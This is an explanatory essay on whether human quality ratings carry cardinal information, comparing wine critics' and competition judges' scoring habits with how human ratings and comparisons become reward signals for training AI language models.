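# What wine scores suggest about treating human preference ratings as cardinal rewards

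## Ordinal scores, cardinal scores and the path from a judgement to a reward

Wine critics publish scores, usually out of 100 or 20, as shorthand for how good they found a wine. Developers of AI language models ask people to judge a model's answers, then use those judgements to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number. They use that number to train the first model. In both cases, a judgement of quality becomes a number, and someone later does arithmetic with it. Whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on how much information the number contains beyond a ranking.

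Suppose three answers score 90, 92 and 96. The third should be the best, but the gap in quality between the second and third may not be twice the gap between the first and second. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established method of training on human judgements, assumes that it is. RLHF maximises a model's average reward, and in an average, a gain of 4 points on one question exactly offsets a loss of 2 points on each of two others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this makes a gap of 5 worth exactly five gaps of 1. They add that an ordinary rating scale with a few labelled points doesn't justify reading scores this way.

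### Stevens's four scales

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was replying to a British committee that had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. He proposed classifying scales by how freely their numbers can be relabelled without losing information. The fewer relabellings a scale allows, the more information its numbers contain.

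| Scale | What the numbers fix | Relabellings that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | which items belong together | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | which item has more | any monotone transformation: the order stays, the spacing may change | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | how differences compare | any affine transformation: multiply by a positive constant, then add another | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
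| Ratio | how many times more one item has | multiplication by a positive constant | length, weight |

Halving the scores 90, 92 and 96 and then subtracting 25 gives 20, 21 and 23. The second gap is still twice the first, because an affine transformation preserves the ratios of differences. Relabelling the original scores as 1, 5 and 6 keeps their order but makes the second gap a quarter of the first. If the rater would have been just as content with 1, 5 and 6, the original scores were ordinal, and the sizes of their gaps can't be meaningfully compared.

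"Cardinal" here means measured on an interval scale. (Stevens reserved "cardinal number" for counting things like eggs and pennies, which uses a ratio scale.) RLHF only requires scores that let us say how much larger one improvement is than another, and an interval scale is enough for that. Calling one answer twice as good as another would also require a true zero, which a cardinal score need not have.

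Opinion scales may not reach even this level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that when people mark their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no evident reason why the step from 5 to 6 should match the step from 6 to 7 in strength of opinion.

Stevens concluded from his table that medians can be used with an ordinal scale, because any order-preserving transformation leaves the same item in the middle, but that means require an interval scale. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, uses mineral hardness to illustrate the problem with averaging ordinal scores. Three minerals at levels 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three minerals at level 3. Replacing each level x with 2 to the power x preserves the order, but the first group then averages about 9.3 and the second 8.

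Statisticians have disputed that rule ever since, and Stevens himself was not strict about it. He conceded that psychologists often average ordinal scores with good results, and that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, mocked the rule with a story about a professor who sells shirt numbers from a machine. When the freshmen complain that theirs are too low, a statistician averages them and finds a mean of 50.3, too far below the whole stock's mean of 54.3 to be chance. The professor objects that the numbers are not even ordinal, and the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, developed Lord's point into an argument that scale type depends on the question as well as the data. In their example, a guest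 at a reception with a raffle used ticket number 126 first as a label for the winner and then to estimate how many people were in the room. For the other side, they quote the measurement theorist R. Duncan Luce, who warned that a conclusion should not depend on an arbitrary choice of representation.

Luce's worry applies more strongly to rewards than Lord's story suggests. Lord's statistician wanted to know whether somebody had tampered with the machine, which is a question about the numbers themselves. A developer who maximises average reward wants better answers, and if the spacing between scores is wrong, a higher average need not mean better answers. Keeping only the ranks does not solve this problem. The statistics blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* points out that anyone who prefers one set of outcomes to another, when each is better in places, has already judged how much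 the good parts outweigh the bad.

Larroulet Philippi's proposal seems the most helpful here. He treats "ordinal" and "interval" as the two ends of a continuum of knowledge about the sizes of the steps between scores. Someone who knows that the steps are unequal, but that none is as much as three times the size of another, knows a good deal more than the order of the scores.

### One model of a score

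A single formula separates several faults that people tend to run together when they complain about scores:

score = round( f_j(q) + noise )

Latent quality, q, is the rater's judgement of how good an item is before it becomes a number. The function f_j is how rater j uses the scale. It always rises with q but can otherwise have any shape. The noise is whatever makes the same rater give the same item a different score on another day. Rounding takes the result to the nearest permitted mark.

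Research on peer review uses similar formulas. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, let f_j be any increasing function and, in their main analysis, leave noise out. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, put the noise inside f_j, so the reviewer misjudges the paper a little and then reports that impression without further error. When a rater compresses the scale, noise inside the function shrinks along with the differences between items, while noise outside it stays the same size.

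**Compression** is the use of only a small part of the available scale. If three answers have latent qualities of 40, 60 and 100, and the rater scores them by f(q) = 86 + 0.1q, the scores are 90, 92 and 96. Qualities from 0 to 100 all receive scores between 86 and 96, but the second gap is still twice the first, as it is in the latent qualities. The function is affine, so the score remains cardinal. Tan and colleagues rely on the same fact when they count qualities as perfectly recovered if they match the true ones up to a positive multiple and a constant, which keeps the gaps in proportion. A narrow band of scores therefore does not show, by itself, whether the scores are ordinal or cardinal.

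**Uneven spacing** is a different fault, in which the same step in score stands for different steps in quality at different points of the scale. A second rater might require 5 units of quality for each point up to 92 and 15 for each point above it. This rater, too, can produce scores of 90, 92 and 96, but from qualities of 30, 40 and 100, so the second gap in quality is six times the first. Uneven spacing can also occur when scores span the full range rather than a narrow band. The function f(q) = q²/100 covers the whole range from 0 to 100 but stretches the top of it, so a step in quality from 20 to 40 adds 12 points to the score, while an equal step from 80 to 100 adds 36.

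**Coarse rounding** loses detail even when f_j is linear. If f(q) = 86 + 0.1q and scores are rounded to whole points, answers of quality 56 and 64 both score 92 despite being eight units apart, while answers of quality 64 and 66 score a full point apart, at 92 and 93. Strictly speaking, no whole-number score directly measures a continuous quality. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) makes this point about happiness surveys, and treats equally spaced thresholds between survey responses as the closest approximation to a cardinal scale. Compression makes rounding worse because each point covers a wider range of quality.

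**Scale-use differences** between raters can make pooled scores fail even as an ordinal measure. Suppose one rater scores an answer of quality q as 86 + 0.1q and another scores it as 70 + 0.2q. The first gives an answer of quality 60 a score of 92, and the second gives an answer of quality 100 a score of 90. Each rater's scores are cardinal on their own, but pooling them ranks the worse answer above the better one. Raters' scales can also differ nonlinearly. In Wang and Shah's example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* distinguishes two requirements for surveys of well-being. One person's answers are cardinal only if their reporting is linear, and comparing answers across people also requires the points to mean the same thing to each person.

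A column on the wine critic Jancis Robinson's website, *What's in a number?* (2013), describes two hypothetical critics who rank a thousand wines identically but give most of them different scores. One gives 19 points to the top three wines and 18.5 to the next four, while the other gives 18 to the top two and then drops to 17.5.

Surveys give some indication of how common each fault is, though in them people rate their own lives, not the work of others. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), around 36% of respondents said they wanted to use the scale perfectly linearly, and most of the rest departed from this only mildly. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers calibration questions that had the same objective answer for everyone, and found substantial differences in how they used the scale.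 On that evidence, differences between raters seem a bigger problem than the bend in any one rater's scale. But even a mild bend can matter. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, argued that economists had not shown that extra income brings less and less happiness, because a bend in how people report their happiness could produce the same pattern.

Oswald's objection shows that the formula assumes differences in q are meaningful. Scores alone cannot establish this, because we could transform q, change f_j to compensate, and get the same scores. According to the wine column, which goes further, quality has no unit at all, and scores are "medals in disguise", names for grades of praise. One reply is that the size of a gap in quality is determined by what someone would give up for it. A developer who would accept clumsier style in many answers to remove one dangerous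 medical error has set a rate of exchange between the two, and Whitfill and Slocum try to elicit such rates by asking people what they would pay for an improvement. This gives "twice the gap" a definite meaning, but only to the extent that people's rates are reasonably stable.

### How judgements become a reward

In preference training, a model writes responses to a set of prompts, and people judge the responses. Engineers then adjust the reward model until its scores agree with the human judgements as closely as possible. The last stage trains the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters never see most of these new responses, so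 the policy learns from the reward model's scores rather than directly from human judgements. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the human judgements without a separate reward model, although a reward function remains implicit in the mathematics, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

The human judgements come in two easily confused forms, ratings and comparisons. In a rating, a person gives a single response a number. The whole formula applies, so the rater's habits of centring, stretching and bending the scale affect the data. In a comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Here f_j has no effect on the choice, because any increasing function preserves order. Noise aside, a rater who puts every score between 86 and 96 will pick the same winner as one who uses the full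 scale.

A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not by how much. A reward model fitted to comparisons still produces numbers with gaps between them, and training uses those gaps. Their size comes from an assumption about choice, most often the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over another depends on the difference between the two rewards. The gaps are therefore a statistical estimate of spacing that no rater reported. A reward model trained on ratings instead learns its gaps from the raters' own spacing, with all its faults. The wine critics' case applies directly to models trained on ratings and only by analogy to models trained on comparisons.

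Graded comparisons fall between ordinal and cardinal scores. Afsharrad and colleagues describe datasets in which annotators mark one response as "slightly better" or "significantly better" than the other. These grades restore some information about the size of the preference, but they also bring back a personal scale, because each annotator decides how large a difference counts as slight.

### Where people still supply the signal

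*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets RLHF, where the reward comes from human judgement, beside two alternatives now in use. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the results are combined into a single reward. An automatic check removes the rater, but developers must still decide how much to reward a correct answer and how to weigh correctness against style or length.

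Even rubric methods often rely on human judgements at an earlier stage. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preference data to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that judges by them, for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also learns its rubrics from human preferences, for judging long research reports. These papers describe methods and don't show what mix of rewards was used to train any particular commercial model.

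An AI judge that assigns marks is also a rater, with its own f_j. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits AI essay markers with tools that educational researchers developed for human examiners. Decades of work on those examiners had shown that two people can agree equally well with a reference score and still differ in severity, meaning how harshly they map quality onto the scale. Checking whether an AI judge's marks correlate with human marks would miss that difference.

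Some designs do not ask the judge for a magnitude. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which concerns models that generate images as well as text, a system drafts five candidate rubrics for each human-labelled pair and checks whether they support the human's choice. During training, the AI judge only names the better of two outputs. The winner receives a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one, regardless of how much better the winner was.

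## How wine critics use their scales

Wine critics publish enough scores, 54,525 from Jancis Robinson alone by 2013, to show how often they use each mark. These frequencies show quite clearly how much of the scale a critic uses, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the steps between scores are equal.

### Two scales and what their numbers mean

Robert Parker, for many years the most influential critic of Bordeaux, introduced the 100-point scale in the first issue of his newsletter, The Wine Advocate. He thought 20-point scales were too inflexible and often produced "compressed and inflated" ratings. His scale runs from 50 to 100. According to The Wine Advocate's *TWA Rating System*, wines in the 50s are unacceptable, those in the 60s have noticeable deficiencies, and those in the 70s are average, sound but unexciting. Wines in the 80s range from barely above average to very good,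 those from 90 to 95 are outstanding, and those from 96 to 100 are extraordinary.

European critics more often score wines out of 20. Robinson's *How we score* (2025) describes only the whole points from 12 to 20. A 12 is faulty or unbalanced, and a 13 is borderline faulty or unbalanced. A 14 is "deadly dull", 15 average, 16 distinguished, 17 superior, 18 a cut above superior, 19 "a humdinger" and 20 truly exceptional.

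Neither set of descriptions suggests that each point marks an equal step in quality. The Wine Advocate's lower bands are ten points wide, while "outstanding" covers six and "extraordinary" five. On Robinson's scale, a wine is perfectly nice at 15 and deadly dull at 14, which sounds like a bigger difference than the one between 17 and 18.

Both publications also judge a wine against its peers. Robinson scores a New Zealand Pinot Noir as a New World Pinot Noir, and warns that an 18.5 for one does not mean it is as good as a great burgundy with the same score. She argues that if she held every wine to the same standard, practically every 1982 Bordeaux would score above 18, and readers would learn little about which to buy. So even a single critic maps quality to scores differently for each style of wine, and a count of all her scores mixes these mappings together.

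Critics can use the whole 100-point scale rather than a narrow band of it. In *What's in a number?*, Alex Hunt describes a British drinks magazine, Imbibe, that appears to do so. A score in the mid-60s there is respectable, and one in the low 80s is outstanding. Hunt had submitted wines to the magazine and found the results terrifying until he understood the convention.

### How much of the scale critics use

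*Standardizing Expert Wine Scores* (Cardebat and Paroissien, 2015) compiles the scores of 15 critics and magazines for Bordeaux wines from 2000 to 2014. The data cover 447 châteaux and 4,333 combinations of château and vintage. All the scores come from the *en primeur* campaign, in which critics taste the new wine in the spring after the harvest and merchants buy it about 18 months before its release.

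Every critic used only part of the scale. Critics scoring out of 100 had an average gap of about 20 points between their lowest and highest scores, with individual gaps ranging from 14 to 29. For critics scoring out of 20, the average gap was about 7.8 points, with individual gaps ranging from 5.5 to 10.

| Critic or magazine | Scale | Lowest and highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
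| Robert Parker | 100 | 71.5 and 99.5 | 90.38 | 3.52 |
| Wine Spectator | 100 | 77 and 98.5 | 90.20 | 3.45 |
| Neal Martin | 100 | 70 and 99 | 90.03 | 3.53 |
| Jancis Robinson | 20 | 12 and 20 | 16.40 | 0.99 |
| René Gabriel | 20 | 12 and 20 | 17.12 | 1.14 |

Critics use nearly the same share of both scales. Parker's 100-point scale starts at 50, so the 20 points they use are 40% of the available range, while 7.8 points out of 20 is 39%. By this measure, Parker's scale did not reduce the compression he complained about. It did give critics somewhat more marks to choose from, since 7.8 points contain only about 16 half-point steps.

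The gap between a critic's lowest and highest scores also overstates the range the critic normally uses, because one very bad wine can widen the gap. Cardebat and Paroissien compared Parker's and Robinson's scores for 1,833 wines that both had rated. Only five of Robinson's scores were below 14, and fewer than one in ten were 15 or lower. If Parker's scores roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 87 and 94, based on the standard deviation in the table.

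Parker's mean score falls in the band that The Wine Advocate calls outstanding, and Robinson's falls between distinguished and superior. These high averages are presumably deserved in part, since the wines come from one of the world's most celebrated regions.

### The numbers critics favour

Scores in a narrow band can still be equally spaced, so evidence of uneven spacing must come from elsewhere. Hunt looked for it in a second column with the same title, which plotted how often several critics gave each score.

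Parker's chart used 43,094 scores published over four years and is bell-shaped, centred on 90, with two irregularities. Scores of 89 are unusually scarce, with fewer of them than 88s, and there is a spike at 90. Parker also gave more 100s than 99s, a difference that was even more marked in two of his books from the late 1990s. Hunt suspects that some borderline wines are nudged up to 90, and that the category of 100-point wines has simply grown large.

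The Bordeaux data above could not have shown this, because Parker's highest score there is 99.5. The Wine Advocate scores wines tasted from the barrel as a range, such as 90–93, and Cardebat and Paroissien presumably used the midpoints.

Other critics favour different scores. Neal Martin, also of The Wine Advocate, gave few 87s and 89s, which suggests a preference for even numbers. Walter Speller, on Robinson's team, gave fewer 15.5s than either 15s or 16s. Hunt attributes this to Speller choosing whole numbers first and using the half point only to separate wines of similar quality.

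The pattern is clearest in the scores of the Australian critic James Halliday. In the 2003 edition of his wine guide, the counts jump at 90 and 94, and Hunt also picks out 87. The guide's verbal grades begin at these scores, with "recommended" at 87, "highly recommended" at 90 and "outstanding" at 94. Hunt infers that Halliday first decides on a grade and then adds a point or two for wines that stand out within it. If so, each score combines a coarse judgement about the grade with a finer one about the wine's place within it, and a point may not mean the same in both.

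Judges favor round numbers even where no grade depends on them. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) cites a competition that asked for scores between 50 and 100, where the distribution of scores spiked at nearly every multiple of five. The analysis of that competition comes from Bodington's earlier *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017).

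Parker's scores spike at 90, but when medals are at stake, scores can bunch just below a threshold instead. In *The 2016 Wines of Portugal Challenge*, Bodington and Malfeito-Ferreira analysed 8,445 scores that 151 judges gave to 1,328 wines. The scores averaged 82.8, with a standard deviation of 7.2, and had local peaks just below the thresholds for bronze (80), silver (85) and gold (90).

The organisers attributed the peaks below the medal lines to judges revising their scores to bring about what they considered a fair distribution of medals. After a panel of five to seven judges had scored a wine, its director could open a short discussion, and each judge could then change the score. Bodington and Malfeito-Ferreira add that judges may also just tend to stop short of a threshold. On either account, a judge who writes 89 may mean "not quite gold" rather than be reporting a measurement that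 happened to fall one point below 90. Under the international rules that the competition followed, a judge marks separate aspects of the wine and the total is their sum. Unless the permitted marks make some totals more common than others, the peaks suggest that some judges chose a total first and fitted the parts to it.

### Why 90 matters, and to whom

De Nicoló (2024) notes in *Wine ratings and commercial reality* that wines scoring 90 or more get special exposure in the press and on shop shelves. Bodington cites Chaudhary and Siegel's study of major wine magazines, which found a sharp increase in scores at 90 and above.

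A panel may be unable to tell an 89-point wine from a 90-point one. De Nicoló calculates the smallest difference between two average scores that is statistically significant for a given panel. If it is 1.5 points, and three wines average 91, 90 and 89, then only the first and last differ significantly. A shop that promotes the first two and ignores the third is relying on a difference between 90 and 89 that the panel's scores do not support.

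Organisers of competitions do not agree on what a 90 earns either. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, list the score bands of five large international competitions:

| Competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Above gold | Entries winning a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 86–89 | 90–94 | 95–96 | 97–100 | 82% |
| International Wine Challenge | 85–89 | 90–94 | 95–100 | none | 71% |
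| Mundus Vini | none | 85–89 | 90–94 | 95–100 | 30% |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 75–79 | 80–89 | 90–100 | none | 83% |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | none | 85–87.9 | 88–91.9 | 92–100 | 30% |

A 90-point wine wins silver at the first two and gold at the other three. The bands also differ in width, with gold covering two whole-number scores at the Decanter awards and eleven at the International Wine & Spirit Competition.

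The table alone does not show whether some of these competitions are more generous than others, because judges know the rules of each competition. A judge who is convinced that a wine deserves gold could write 90 at Mundus Vini and 95 at the International Wine Challenge, choosing the score to match the medal. Alternatively, judges could give the wine 90 in both places and leave the organisers to award different medals. To tell which is happening, we would need scores from the same judges for the same wines under both sets of rules.

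### What a histogram can and cannot show

A similar ambiguity affects the critics' charts. The number of wines with a given score depends on two things: how much of the quality scale that score covers, and how many wines lie in that part of it. In symbols, for a large number of wines N,

count at score s ≈ N × w(s) × p(s)

where w(s) is the width of the range of latent quality that receives score s, and p(s) is the density of wines within that range. With equal spacing, w(s) is the same for every score. A histogram only gives the product of w and p.

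Suppose a critic gives 80 wines an 88, 50 wines an 89 and 130 wines a 90. If the three scores cover equally wide ranges of quality, wines of 89-point quality must be oddly rare. If the wines are instead spread evenly in quality, the range that earns a 90 is 2.6 times as wide as the range that earns an 89.

Uneven spacing is a much better explanation for a sudden spike like this. Grapes and weather are unlikely to produce plenty of wines at 88 and 90 but few in between, and even less likely to produce clusters where Halliday's grades begin or just below the medal lines in Portugal. I don't think the critics' use of the scale explains all of it, though.

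Bodington cautions that sample bias may explain some of Hunt's results and some of Chaudhary and Siegel's. If a magazine tends not to print reviews of wines that just miss 90, for instance, 89s will be scarce in print even if its critics award them often.

The overall slope of a histogram is far harder to interpret than a spike. Suppose a critic gives five times as many 90s as 95s. If the scores are equally spaced, wines of 95-point quality are a fifth as common as wines of 90-point quality. If a 95 covers twice as wide a range of quality as a 90, they are only a tenth as common. If both levels of quality are equally common, a 95 covers a fifth of the range that a 90 does. With the same counts, a point near the top could therefore stand for more or less quality than a point lower down. For any assumed spacing, some distribution of quality will reproduce the histogram exactly.

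Parker's surplus of 100s has a separate explanation, which is that the scale stops there. A 100 covers every wine above its lower boundary, while a 99 covers only a limited range of quality. Even a critic whose steps were perfectly equal below 100 could give more 100s than 99s if enough wines were good enough. But a ceiling doesn't always have this effect, as the charts for Robinson and her colleagues decline smoothly all the way to the top.

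The same problem arises in comparisons between critics. As a proportion of wines tasted, Robinson gave 18.5 a hundred times as often as Speller, and Hunt presents Speller as the stricter marker. In a note in the column, the editor points out that Robinson tastes many more top wines. Both explanations may be right, and the two histograms do not show how much each contributes.

Between the 2003 and 2014 editions of Halliday's guide, the most common score rose from 85 to 94, and the proportion of wines scoring 96 or 97 quadrupled. Hunt asks whether Australian wine had improved that much or Halliday had become more generous, and finds both hard to deny.

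The Portuguese scores that Bodington and Malfeito-Ferreira studied have a longer tail below the average than above it, and the wines' average scores drop steeply at the bottom. They took this to mean that judges felt more strongly against the worst wines than in favour of the best, but acknowledged that the scale itself could produce some of the asymmetry. A judge who gives an average wine a score in the 80s has far more room to go down than up.

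### Do the gaps mean anything?

Bodington's 2023 review concludes from the bunching that scores which look cardinal "may be more accurately interpreted as ordinal". Hunt goes further and argues that a single score contains no information unless the reader knows how the critic uses the scale, and that a pair of scores shows only which wine the critic preferred.

In *Testing a Mixture of Rank Preference Models on Judges' Scores*, Bodington (2015) had earlier found evidence pointing the other way. He examined how lopsided the judges' scores were at two well-known tastings, the 1976 Judgment of Paris and the 2012 Judgment of Princeton, and concluded that the unequal gaps between scores did not look random. If so, replacing the scores with ranks would throw away information about how strongly a judge preferred one wine to another. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2020) object similarly that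 ranks put neighbouring wines one place apart, so an expert cannot leave more space between some than others. A judge who gives three wines 95, 94 and 80 probably means that the third is far behind, but ranking them first, second and third hides that gap.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because gaps between scores can be informative without being proportional to differences in quality. Gaps can also be non-random for reasons that have little to do with quality. For example, a judge who habitually avoids 89 will leave regular gaps around it. The 2015 result is therefore good evidence that the sizes of gaps are not meaningless, but it does not show that each point represents the same difference in quality.

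The bunching mostly casts doubt on small differences near a favoured number. The 14 points between 80 and 94 would stand for less than the single point between 94 and 95 only if that last step were more than 14 times as large as the average step below it, which would be an extreme distortion. Assuming the scale is not that distorted is much weaker than assuming equal spacing, but it is enough to conclude that the 14-point gap is larger. It does not show that the gap is 14 times as large, and for the step from 89 to 90, even judging which gap is larger is unsafe.

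## Why scores fall in a narrow band and what that costs

Scores can fall in a narrow band because the wines were nearly equal, or because the critic gave nearly equal scores to wines that differed a lot. In the first case it is harder to tell which wine is better, while in the second the reader may lose nothing.

### Where the narrow band comes from

Most of the scores that the wine writer Jamie Goode publishes on his website fall between 90 and 94. In wineanorak's *What I really think about scoring wine*, he says this is mainly because he never writes up many of the wines he tastes. At supermarket tastings he gives plenty of scores in the 80s and only a few in the 90s, but he leaves out most of those wines because they don't suit his readers. When he judges at the International Wine Challenge, his scores are well spread between 80 and 100.

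This is range restriction, a reduced spread of items caused by selection. In competitions it mostly happens before anyone tastes, since a producer who expects no medal has little reason to enter. Goode scores first and selects afterwards, but the weak wines are also missing from the set his readers see.

Raters' habits can also narrow the band. A lenient rater scores everything high. Goode once had a boss who hated performance appraisals and gave him 100% on every count, so the company learned nothing about his work from the scores. Raters may also give mostly scores near the middle of a scale, a habit known as central tendency, or avoid its ends.

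People who label data for AI research have similar habits, though these vary. In *SHOE* (2026), annotators rated similarity from 0 to 4 using shared criteria. Two of them kept mostly to the middle, while one gave more 0s than the others and another gave the most 4s. By contrast, in a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on training models to ask good research questions, over 85% of the annotators' ratings on a five-point scale were either 1 or 5.

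The aesthetic ratings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) varied even more from person to person. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Yet each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's ranking at between 0.71 and 0.87. The annotators seem to have disagreed more about how to use the scale than about which items were better.

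Critics also have a reason to score high that has nothing to do with the wine. Goode admits that his scores have risen over 20 years because he tries to stay in the range of his peers, who have raised theirs, presumably so that people will cite them. If he alone used more of the scale, he would have to explain to a producer that 72 was a good score. The French critic Michel Bettane similarly complains in *The numbers have it for now* (2025) that scores are almost entirely confined to the top of the scale, which pleases both the critics whose scores appear online and the producers who thank them for it.

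Wine scores stop at 100, so rising scores eventually push the best wines closer together. A three-point increase for every wine preserves the gaps between them only if none already scores above 97. Goode has four points, from 94 to 98, to separate a "really interesting wine" from one of the world's truly great ones.

### The same wine in different company

A rater's habits can also depend on what else is on the table. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items in a set and partly by its rank. The notes *theories of contextual judgement* give the formulas. For an item of quality s in a set of N items, ranked from the worst upwards:

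range value R = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

frequency value F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

judgement J = wR + (1 − w)F

Experiments suggest that w is about 0.5, so the two values count about equally. Suppose a judge converts J to points by the rule 80 + 20J and tastes a wine of quality 70 in three flights, or groups of wines tasted together.

| Qualities of the five wines | R for the 70 | F for the 70 | J | Score |
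|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60, **70**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 92.5 |
| 40, **70**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 87.5 |
| 60, **70**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 85 |

The wine scores five points lower in the second flight than in the first because more of the other wines are better than it, although the best and worst wines are equally good in both flights. It loses another 2.5 points when the organisers replace the weakest wine with a better one.

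The theory also gives a reason for uneven spacing. In the first flight, a rise in quality from 60 to 70 adds about 4.2 points to the score, but a rise from 70 to 100, a step three times as large, adds only 7.5. The judge spreads scores further apart where more wines are close in quality. Equal steps in quality produce equal steps in score only if the wines are evenly spread, as in the last flight.

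Taken literally, the formula implies that judges use the whole scale every time, because the worst item in any set gets a J of 0 and the best gets 1. Goode's scores of 90 to 94 fit the theory only if he compares each published wine with a much larger set, including the ones he tasted and left out. That seems plausible for a professional who remembers many wines.

Some evidence suggests that people who judge AI models also have a long memory of what they have seen. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose a winner, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month,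 against an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, and the combined share for those pairs went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Individual voters also became harsher, so changes in who voted can't fully explain the trend. During 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People raised their standard for an acceptable answer, but their choice of the better answer stayed much the same.

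Chen and colleagues also found that seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next. The standard seems to shift over months, as better models become familiar. The data can't prove that familiarity is the cause, because the average quality of the models rose almost exactly in step with time. The votes also don't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely and found more flaws.

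### What selection costs

The cost of range restriction has a simple formula. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and latent quality in the full set of items. Let u be the standard deviation of quality in the selected set, divided by its standard deviation in the full set. The correlation in the selected set is then

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the scores into quality and noise. If that variance is 1 in the full set, differences in quality account for ρ² of it and noise for the other 1 − ρ². Selection shrinks the quality part to ρ²u² but doesn't change the noise. The correlation in the selected set is the square root of quality's share of the remaining variance.

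If ρ is 0.8 and selection halves the spread of quality, then u is 0.5. The variance due to quality falls from 0.64 to 0.16 while the noise stays at 0.36, so r = 0.4 / √0.52, or about 0.55, even though the judge is as skilled as before.

If quality and noise both follow bell curves, these scores rank 80% of randomly chosen pairs of wines correctly in the full set, but only 69% in the selected set. Two equally skilled judges who make independent errors would agree on the better of two wines 72% of the time in the full set and 60% of the time in the selected set.

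If the noise is part of the judge's impression, affine compression shrinks it along with the differences in quality, so the correlation stays at 0.8.

Compression does lose information when noise enters after the judge has narrowed the range of scores. Suppose a critic halves the spread of her scores, but the noise in them stays the same size in points. Her scores then have the same mix of quality and noise as the selected set above, and the correlation again falls to 0.55. In both cases, the loss depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread.

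Rounding usually lowers the correlation between scores and quality only slightly. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. Parker's Bordeaux scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5, so rounding would lower the correlation by well under 1%.

Averaging the scores of four independent judges makes up for the lost spread. It cuts the variance of the noise from 0.36 to 0.09, which brings the correlation in the selected set back up to 0.8. Halving the spread of quality therefore quadruples the number of judges needed for the same correlation.

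### Serving the same wine three times

Measuring a judge's noise directly requires serving the same wine more than once without telling the judge. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports a test that did this every year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

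About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The samples came from one bottle and were served in one flight, so the spread can't be due to differences between bottles or a change in the judge's mood from one day to the next. A one-point change can move a wine near a boundary into another medal group, but a range from bronze to gold spans all of silver, which is hard to explain in the same way.

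Later experiments found similar noise. *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (Bodington, 2023) summarises several of them and puts the average standard deviation of a judge's repeated ratings at about 1.3 steps on a ten-step scale. The California State Fair has used such a scale, from no award through bronze, silver and gold, with a plus and a minus for each medal. At that level of noise, the difference between two ratings of the same wine has a standard deviation of about 1.8 steps, and each medal colour is only three steps wide. About 10% of judges at the fair gave ratings that Bodington could not distinguish from random ones.

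He also reanalysed a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where 15 judges scored each of two flights of eight wines, again with one wine repeated three times. One judge gave the repeated wine 70, 80 and 85.

If a judge's noise is 1.3 steps, the standard deviation of the wines' quality must be about 1.7 steps for a correlation of 0.8. If selection halves that standard deviation to about 0.9, the noise is larger than the differences the judge is trying to detect.

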